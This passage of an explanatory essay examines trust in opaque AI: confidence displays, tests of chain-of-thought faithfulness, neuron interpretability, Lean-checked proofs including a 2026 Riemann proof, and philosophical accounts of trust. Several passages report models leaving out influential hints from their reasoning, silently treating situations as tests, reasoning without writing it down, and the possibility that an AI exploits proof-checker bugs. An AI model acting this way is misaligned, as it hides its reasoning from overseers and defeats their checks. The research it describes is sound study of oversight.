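Bansal's participants, who saw the AI's confidence along with its advice, did better than either people or the AI alone. But nobody in the experiment saw the advice without the confidence figures, so the figures may not have caused the improvement. In the meal experiment, one group saw a message stating the AI's confidence when it was low, and they did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

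A more recent experiment, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. The three groups reported almost the same confidence in their decisions (5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale) and did not differ reliably in how much they said they relied on the AI. People were about a quarter of a point more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high. They were also slightly more confident when its advice was right, but the difference was too small for their confidence to be much use as a guide to whether the advice was right.

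*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also reports Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did. People's confidence in their own answers matters too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whose first answers differed from the AI's switched to its answer in 81.8% of cases when they had the lowest confidence in their own, but in only 35.9% when they had the highest. This analysis covered just 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. If the pattern holds more widely, a machine's stated confidence will be least helpful to people who are confident and wrong.

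### Does a model's written reasoning give its real reasons?

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers can easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer. In a smaller study before their experiment, Kim and colleagues found that nine of 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least partly faithful to how it worked. The researchers caution that users cannot check whether such explanations are faithful, and that even developers find it extremely difficult.

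Researchers can partly test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option from the one it chose. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, the hint was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If a model switches on 100 questions and mentions the hint on 25 of them, its faithfulness score is 25%. On the other 75, its reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer.

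Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. Across 498 questions, scores ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did.

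The newer scores are mostly higher, but they are hard to compare with the old ones. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall scores differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Scores also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged a user's suggested answer only 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though short answers leave out many things.

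*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and find an argument that then determines its answer, so its reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of dishonesty, but the omission can still matter to a user. If the hint is wrong, the argument for it must contain a mistake, and a user would notice "a professor said so" as a warning more easily than a subtle flaw in the argument.

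Even incomplete written reasoning can help people monitor models for misconduct, because a model that plans something harmful may write down part of the plan. But newer models may need to write down less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. What such a model does write may be true but leave out most of its reasoning.

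### Is opacity permanent?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand a network by examining its internal workings instead of relying on what it writes. A neuron in a network is a unit that combines many inputs into one number, its activation. For years, most researchers thought individual neurons were hard to understand because they seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

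In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

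Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

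These findings suggest that neural networks are less opaque in principle than many people thought. But a label for each neuron is not enough for a user to judge one answer. She also needs to know which neurons affected the answer, how they worked together and whether the answer is true.

The number of neurons alone makes this difficult. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of a model they tested made its predictions only slightly worse. That left about 320 active neurons in each layer for each token (a word or part of a word). If a model has 40 such layers and writes an answer of 200 tokens, it uses about 2.6 million activations, and reading a label for each one, at one a second without stopping, would take about a month.

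Larger models may be even harder to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about 20 times as many as the smallest. Software could pick out the few neurons that matter most to an answer, but the user would then have to rely on its selection.

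Readable neurons can also produce a false answer. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. A reader who sees it active can tell that the model is processing something about the ship, but not whether the year it gives for the sinking is correct. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. Even a reader who understood all of them might still have to look up the year to check the answer.

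Interpretability seems more useful for finding faults that affect many answers. If a hospital's model treated asthma as a sign of low risk, as the pneumonia records suggested, its developers might find a neuron that responds to asthma and makes the model more likely to recommend discharge. They could then correct the model before any doctor used it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, though classifiers trained to detect harmful text usually did so better than neurons.

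Another method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the original information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found.

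Humphreys argued that opacity is relative to a person and a moment. It is decreasing for specialists, but may not be for the bookkeeper. Even specialists now have more modest aims. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand fully how models work, but now gives more attention to catching and explaining misbehaviour.

### Making answers cheap to check

Lumbroso argues that explanations improve people's judgement when they give the reader something to check. A check is worth making only if it is expected to save more than it costs, which may explain why. When a program is right 95% of the time and an error costs $1,000, a check that catches 60% of errors is worth $30. A bookkeeper who needs $40 worth of time to find the relevant tax rule should not check, but she should if the program cites the rule and she needs only $10 worth of time. If the explanation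 merely convinces her that the program is right 99% of the time, she will think a check is worth $6 and skip it even when it would take only $10 worth of time.

Several results fit this view. Highlighted words did not save Bansal's participants much work, because they still had to read the review to know whether the highlights were representative. Lumbroso contrasts highlights with explanations that show similar examples, which Chen and colleagues found in 2023 did improve decisions. Kim's sources gave people something to check, as did those of Theta's explanations that contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared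 with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

The arguments that Bansal's participants saw for the logic questions are harder to square with the view that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. Anyone can in principle check a two-sentence argument, yet the arguments did not improve overall accuracy. A defender of the view can plausibly reply that the arguments were not easy to check, because judging one takes about as much skill as answering the question. But the view becomes circular if researchers call a check easy only when it works. To avoid this, they would have to measure first how long people take to check an answer when told to, and then see whether quicker checks lead people to rely on the machine at the right times.

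Even easy checks don't help when people have no reason to make them. Buçinca's simulated AI made mistakes by missing the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, but it listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have spotted the omission by comparing the list with the photograph of the meal. When the AI made this mistake, only 8% of those who saw its advice and explanation at once found the right ingredient, compared with about half of those without AI. Likewise, most of Kim's participants accepted the claim about Brazil and other answers whose explanations contradicted them, and Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong prices that they could have checked by adding two numbers.

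Combining an easy check with a reason to make it may help. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received payment and feedback, and Buçinca's did so when they had to think first. None of these experiments varied the effort of checking separately from the incentive to check, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Designers can also leave some of the checking to software. Kim and colleagues suggest that a program could highlight contradictions in an explanation, so that a reader would see the conflicting figures of 213 million and 430 million marked without having to suspect anything first.

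## Can a computer-checked proof replace human understanding?

Software can do much more of the checking in mathematics than in most other work. A mathematician can accept a proof from a source she cannot follow, such as an AI model, if a separate program has checked every step. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this gives her mathematical knowledge. The argument began with a famous proof that included a part only a computer had worked through.

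### A proof nobody could survey

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than 1,000 hours of computer time. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if there were one, would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used the computer to check that any map needing five colours and containing one of these arrangements could be reduced to a smaller map that also needed five colours. There could therefore be no smallest map needing five colours, which means that no map needs five.

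In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changes what mathematical knowledge is. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can follow each step and be convinced by reasoning alone. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. People accepted it because they believed the machine had run correctly, which is an empirical belief, like trust in a laboratory scale. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must also accept that people can know some mathematics partly by experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, and was better only because we have evidence that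 computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians had always used long calculations, and had trusted from experience that whoever did them made no mistakes. Tyler Burge later compared relying on a computer with relying on memory. Someone halfway through a long proof has to remember that she established the earlier steps, and few people would say this makes her theorem an experimental result.

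These replies seem right about what justifies belief, since people can also make mistakes when they survey a proof. In 1981, Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part of the four-colour proof that people had checked by hand, which Appel and Haken then repaired. But the replies do not address another complaint. Mathematicians had learned that the theorem was true without learning much about why. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that this, more than any doubt about the result, explained the controversy.

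### How a proof assistant works

In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole four-colour proof, including the computer's part, for a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which people write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, which dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the repeated rechecking that Lean spares them, since a tiny error can invalidate a proof that seemed complete.

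To prove in Lean that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, the user first writes the claim as a formal statement: for every natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. The proof must then reach that statement in small steps, each following by a fixed rule from a definition, an axiom or something already proved. Suppose p is even. Then 2 divides p. The only divisors of a prime are 1 and itself, so p must be 2, which contradicts the assumption that p is greater than 2.

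People rarely write every step of a computer-checked proof themselves. Programs called tactics fill in routine steps, and an AI model can write the entire proof. A small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the result. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search", because if a tactic or an AI makes a bad suggestion, the kernel rejects the resulting proof.

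A reliable checker lets us use proofs from a source that is both opaque and unreliable. Suppose only one in 1,000 of an AI's proofs is valid, and the checker accepts every valid proof and one invalid proof in a million. Out of a billion attempts, it would accept a million valid proofs and 999 invalid ones, so 99.9% of the accepted proofs would be valid. A check that caught 60% of errors, like the bookkeeper's, would let through about 400 million invalid proofs. The calculation assumes that the invalid proofs contain ordinary mistakes. An AI that searched for flaws in the checker could get an invalid proof accepted far more often than one time in a million.

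### What still needs trust

According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal version is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

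People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a version of the claim about odd primes with the extra condition that p equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem applies to no numbers, yet the kernel accepts it.

A reader who knows Lean can spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. A statement can also be correct but cover less than readers assume. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code.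 Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until it passes Lean's check, so the check may give no support to the written proof. They say this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps. It doesn't count against the theorem if the formal statement is right, because the Lean version is then itself a proof.

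Readers must also trust the axioms. A proof could assume its conclusion as a new axiom, so Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Most of Lean's mathematics uses three standard ones. One of them, the axiom of choice, lets mathematicians pick an element from any non-empty collection without giving a rule for picking it. Some mathematicians avoid it, but most use it routinely.

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda,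 a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently, because that copy had a different bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical about independent checkers because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that the checker nanoda caught all of them. This only partly answers Paulson, because the researcher was looking for those mistakes and no published theorem depended on them. Independence matters here, as it did in Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program. A third checker, lean4lean, shared a bug with the kernel because its author had copied the design of the faulty part.

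Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own soundness. Joachim Breitner supervised Anthropic's Claude as it wrote one called con-leche, along with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Lean's original kernel checked that proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. The assumption cannot be removed altogether, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

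Finally, the checker runs on a computer, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the operating system and the hardware among the things a user still has to trust. Con-leche also depends on the compiler that turns its code into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, producing a second checker called con-ron. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, argues that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers. A proof's size can also make it hard to check independently. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he finished on a machine that Anthropic lent him. Checking is less independent if it requires the producer's computers than if anyone can do it at home.

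### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For large enough values of s, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that there was no paper in English. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written.

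The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this quickly because they did not have to read the proof. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's proof. Two programs confirmed that he had proved exactly this statement, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors.

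Several checkers then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche took just over three minutes on a large computer and nanoda took about 28. The theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland published the exported proof so that others could repeat the checks.

Claude helped with both the proof and the checking. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and another mathematician, Michael Rubinstein, used Claude Code to run their tests. This would be a serious weakness if the results depended on trusting Claude, but nanoda and Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run them without Claude.

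On 25 November, less than a week after the original proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same statements and that six kernels accepted it. At ten seconds a line, reading day and night, the original would take more than five years and the short version about nine days. By that measure, the original was impossible to survey, while surveying the short version would be exhausting but possible. Surveyability in Tymoczko's sense therefore depends on how a proof is written as well as on what it proves.

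People can read every line of a proof and still not understand it. With the help of AI, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory. The version of 22 November derived the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other claims and did not prove any of them outright. At that point, mathematicians could be sure of the theorem, but the best guide to its proof still lacked the central part of the argument. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, says formal verification alone does not meet its rules and mathematicians must also understand the proof.

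An institution could defend such a rule without doubting the theorem. Number theorists had already worked out many consequences of the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it, and the Lean proof is enough to confirm them. It is less useful to a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem, because she has to know which idea made it work. An AI might adapt the method for her, but she would need to understand enough to decide which problems were worth solving.

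Formalizing mathematics too hastily could make understanding harder to recover. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but warn that a badly planned rush to put all of mathematics into Lean would probably do lasting damage.

### Authors who cannot explain their theorems

Checking every proof by computer would not solve the problems that led STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, to change its rules. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee for the 2027 conference writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. The committee gives three reasons for the changes: too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who cannot answer basic questions about their own papers.

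Submissions to STOC are now public and must carry their authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. They could therefore reject a correct solution to an important problem because none of its authors can explain it.

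The video is an imperfect test of understanding. An author could rehearse an explanation written by an AI, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. A short live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of the committee's time. The conference received 1,665 submissions, according to STOC's public list, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. Watching a 25-minute video for each submission would take almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which may therefore do more to deter authors who don't understand their papers than to identify them.

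Despite the cap on submissions, the total exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 that the committee had thought reasonable to expect. The cap may have kept the total from going higher, but a limit of five papers has little effect when many new authors submit one each.

### What can be checked this way?

A proof assistant can settle whether an answer is right if somebody can state exactly what a right answer is and the answer follows by logic from definitions and accepted assumptions. Many questions about software meet both conditions. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) took cryptographic code written for real use, translated it into Lean and had AI systems prove that it matched a formal specification, an exact description of what the code should do. Lean's kernel checked every proof, so nobody had to trust the AI that wrote it.

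A specification covers only the properties written into it. De Moura describes how an AI rewrote a file-compression program in Lean and proved that compressing a file smaller than about a gigabyte and then decompressing it always gives back the original. Users care most about this property, but a program that left every file unchanged would also have it, and would save no space. The proof also covers only the source code, so anyone who runs the program still relies on the compiler.

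Most decisions that people want a machine's advice on fail at least one of the two conditions. Lean could check that a tax program adds up a bookkeeper's expenses and applies the rates correctly, but not that a restaurant bill was for a business dinner. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, but no chain of logical steps leads from the shadows on an X-ray to the disease, because other conditions can cast the same shadows. Engineers could prove that a diagnostic program follows a published guideline or never recommends more than a maximum dose, but not that the guideline suits a particular patient or that a nurse entered the patient's weight correctly. Doctors can check some diagnoses later with a biopsy or by seeing how the patient fares, but this track record shows only how often the program is right, while a valid proof settles the particular case.

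Sentencing is even further from mathematics. A program could prove that a prison term lies within the legal limits and that a court has correctly deducted the days already served. But two judges can agree about the facts and the law and still choose terms that differ by years, because they give different weight to deterrence, remorse or the harm to the victim. No later test reveals which of them was right. Somebody would have to decide how much each factor should count before writing a formal specification of a just sentence, and Lean could then confirm only that a sentence followed from those decisions.

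## Can a machine be trusted, or only the people who answer for it?

A judge can explain why she chose a longer prison term and later admit that she was wrong. A program that recommends a term can print an explanation or an apology, but it has nothing to lose if either is false. Many philosophers conclude that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. The dispute is partly about the word "trust" and partly about what people can demand, and from whom, when a machine harms them.

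Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. A triage program, which ranks patients by how urgently they need a doctor, puts her near the bottom of the list, and the nurse accepts the ranking. Four hours later, a doctor finds that she is having a heart attack and that the delay has permanently damaged her heart. The program's maker had told the hospital that the program misses no more than 2% of urgent patients.

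### Disappointment and betrayal

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier described trust as reliance on another person's good will. People often rely on each other without trusting each other in this sense. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits, not his good will.

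For Baier, trusting someone usually means letting them look after something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. The woman trusted the hospital's staff with her health. If the nurse saw how ill the woman was and made her wait out of spite, the nurse betrayed her. The program had neither good will nor ill will towards her.

Trust may not require good will, even between people. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley's theory allows for this, because she thinks trusting someone means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to meet it. A nurse makes a commitment by taking the job, however she feels about her patients, but a program makes no commitment.

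*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) lists five elements of trusting someone to do something: confidence that they will do it, belief in their competence, vulnerability if they fail, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief about their motive. The first three can apply when a nurse relies on a triage program. Ryan argues that the other two make no sense there, because the program feels nothing for anyone and cannot bear moral responsibility.

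Some theorists define trust as a rational prediction of what someone will do, whatever the motive, and AI can be trusted in that sense. Ryan replies that this is only reliance, and borrows an example from the philosopher Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict that he will keep treating them well, but they hardly trust him.

The nurse does trust the program by Lee and See's definition, which requires only an expectation of help and something to lose. Ryan would call the same attitude reliance, and so far the disagreement is only about which word to use. Ryan's more important claim is that calling AI trustworthy can divert responsibility from the people who make and use it, as when a hospital tells the woman "the program let you down" without saying who chose it.

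Ryan's argument covers only AI built for specific tasks. Newer models can do many more kinds of work, but that alone doesn't give them good will or make them suitable targets for blame. Ryan's argument also doesn't rule out that some machine could be trusted. Karen Jones, whose theory resembles Baier's, allowed in 1996 that people could trust an artificial agent, though not mere machinery (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*).

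### Trust without good will

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and group the philosophers who think people can trust AI by how they handle that factor. Some credit AI with a minimal kind of agency. Starke and colleagues compare AI to a Berlin key, which people can remove from the lock only by locking the door, so it helps make them lock up. Ferrario and colleagues drop the moral element and say that people trust a system when they rely on it without monitoring it. Nickel keeps the moral element but places the obligations on the system's makers, and Sutrop thinks we only ever trust the makers and users. Durán and Pozzi doubt that a minimal agent could be responsible for anything, which seems right, since a key has no obligations to the people who use it.

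Nguyen offers a better case for trusting objects themselves. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at each step. On firm ground she thinks about other things, and if it gives way she feels something stronger than disappointment. Nguyen compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own failing memory. In both cases, something a person had made part of how they think and act has stopped working.

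Nguyen argues that a climber can trust her rope itself, and not only its manufacturer, because whether to trust an old rope depends on what has happened to it since it left the factory. The makers of many machine-learning systems do not understand how those systems work, so trust in these systems cannot be only trust in their makers. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, agrees that people trust objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust in objects and in one's own senses as more basic than reliance with an extra factor added.

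Nguyen's theory describes the nurse well. After months of sensible rankings, she stopped asking whether each one was right, and she may now feel that the program betrayed her. The patient, however, may never have heard of the program. Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism, so the theory does not identify anyone to complain to. It does suggest a complaint that the hospital lacked good enough evidence to let its staff stop questioning the program.

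*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) ties trust to a contract, meaning a stated or implied promise about how a system will behave. A user trusts the system to keep a particular contract if she expects it to do so and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's actual ability to keep the contract. This account is useful because people can test whether the system did what its maker promised.

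The contract in the triage case requires that the program miss no more than 2% of urgent patients. If 5,000 urgent patients come in each year, it can miss about 100 of them without breaching the contract. If it misses 150, the true rate is almost certainly above 2%, and the hospital can complain to the maker. The woman may have no such complaint, because she could be one of the expected 100. The contract limits only the overall miss rate and guarantees nothing to any one patient, whereas a nurse has a duty to each of them.

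The hospital could give her a firmer claim by also adding a contract about individual cases, for example that any adult with nausea and jaw pain will have a heart tracing within ten minutes. If she waited longer, she could show that somebody had broken a promise to her, even without knowing the program's error rate.

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion base a system's trustworthiness on its functions. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, in their theory, a system gets functions from its designers' intentions and its history of successful performance, and these functions create obligations. An AI is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet them. Good will can add to trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. Kelp and Simion (2024) defend the theory against four critics in *Trustworthy AI*.

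On this theory, a program whose function is to find urgent patients did not do what it ought to have done for the woman. But this is the "ought" in "a clock ought to keep time", and she can no more demand an apology from the program than from a clock. If its designers instead tuned it to shorten the average wait, it may have worked as intended while she sat in the waiting room. Her complaint would then be about the function people chose for it.

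Nickel's version deals with this better. In it, a doctor who lets a program answer a question for her expects it to work properly, and its makers have a moral obligation to ensure that it does. Durán and Pozzi object that this seems to turn trust in AI into trust in its makers. That may be a weakness in a theory of trust in machines, but it does mean the patient has someone to complain to.

### Science as a chain of trust

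The doctor who finally treats the woman also depends on other people, because she ran neither the blood test nor the trials of the drug she prescribes. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that much of our knowledge depends on others in this way. Nobody in a large research team can check everything that supports its results, so each member has to trust the others. Either only the team as a whole knows the result, or a person can know something while relying on trust in her colleagues for part of the evidence she lacks.

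Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists need to trust each other in the moral sense, because a colleague who invents data has betrayed them. Peer review reduces how much they have to take on trust, but they then have to trust the reviewers. They also need to trust colleagues to make acceptable choices where the evidence doesn't settle the matter, such as how many false alarms to tolerate to avoid missing a real effect.

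Scientists constantly use instruments they do not understand. Koskinen accepts this as long as somebody else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. A biologist who knows no optics can trust the people who built her microscope. But nobody can follow how an opaque neural network reaches its results, so on Koskinen's view nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them, and scientists who use them have nobody to trust in this way. Computational reliabilists would point to test results, but Koskinen objects that this leaves open who is responsible.

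Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small printed patch, designed by Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster whatever else is in it. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake.

Perhaps a scientist and her AI could count as one agent, with the scientist answering for both. She already answers for conclusions that depend on her own memory, which is opaque to her too. Koskinen replies that scientists do not normally accept what happens in somebody's head as a justification. They ask for evidence that others can examine, and an opaque AI may supply only its answer. This objection applies to a triage ranking, which comes with no such evidence, but not to a proof that Lean has checked, which others can examine whichever AI wrote it.

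### Can makers, testers and users fill the gap?

Koskinen seems to ask too much by requiring whoever answers for an instrument to understand it fully. Drug companies answered for aspirin long before anybody knew how it worked. They could answer for how they made the drug and what they told doctors about it, even though they could not explain each patient's reaction. People can answer for a triage program in the same way, and who should do so depends on what went wrong.

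| What happened | Who should answer, and for what |
|---|---|
| The program learned from records that included few heart attacks without chest pain | The maker, for its choice of data |
| The program missed 1% of urgent men and 6% of urgent women, but the test report gave only the average | The testers, for hiding a known weakness |
| The maker had warned against using the program without a second assessment at night | The hospital, for ignoring the warning |
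| The nurse saw that the woman was grey and sweating, and had time to act | The nurse, for following the ranking anyway |
| Everybody was careful, and this was one of the expected misses | The hospital, for deciding that the error rate was acceptable |

In the last case, nobody was careless, but somebody decided to expose patients to a known risk and can explain why. The decision may have been good. If nurses working alone miss 4% of urgent patients, the program halves the number of people harmed in this way.

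Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen the fault. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns for itself, its makers may have too little control over it to be fairly held responsible. Ryan answers that companies are responsible for ensuring that their products do not harm people, and that makers of self-driving cars already accept this responsibility. His answer is convincing about who should pay, since a company can pay for harm without having done anything blameworthy, but less convincing about blame, which usually requires that somebody could have known better.

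Some of the value judgments that concern Koskinen are also ones that nobody chose. The maker can openly choose how many false alarms to accept for each heart attack found, but training may lead the program to miss more patients in one group than in another without anyone choosing this. Testers can look for such differences, but only between groups they think to compare.

Sharing responsibility among several parties also lets each of them blame another. Joanna Bryson warns that companies will try to escape liability by pointing to a system's autonomy. They can also blame the user, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that a person with formal control over a system may be too slow to intervene, or may not understand it well enough. A nurse with 90 seconds for each patient can do little more than read the ranking. If the hospital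 blames her for accepting it, she is answering for a decision she had no real chance to make.

### The user as a handler

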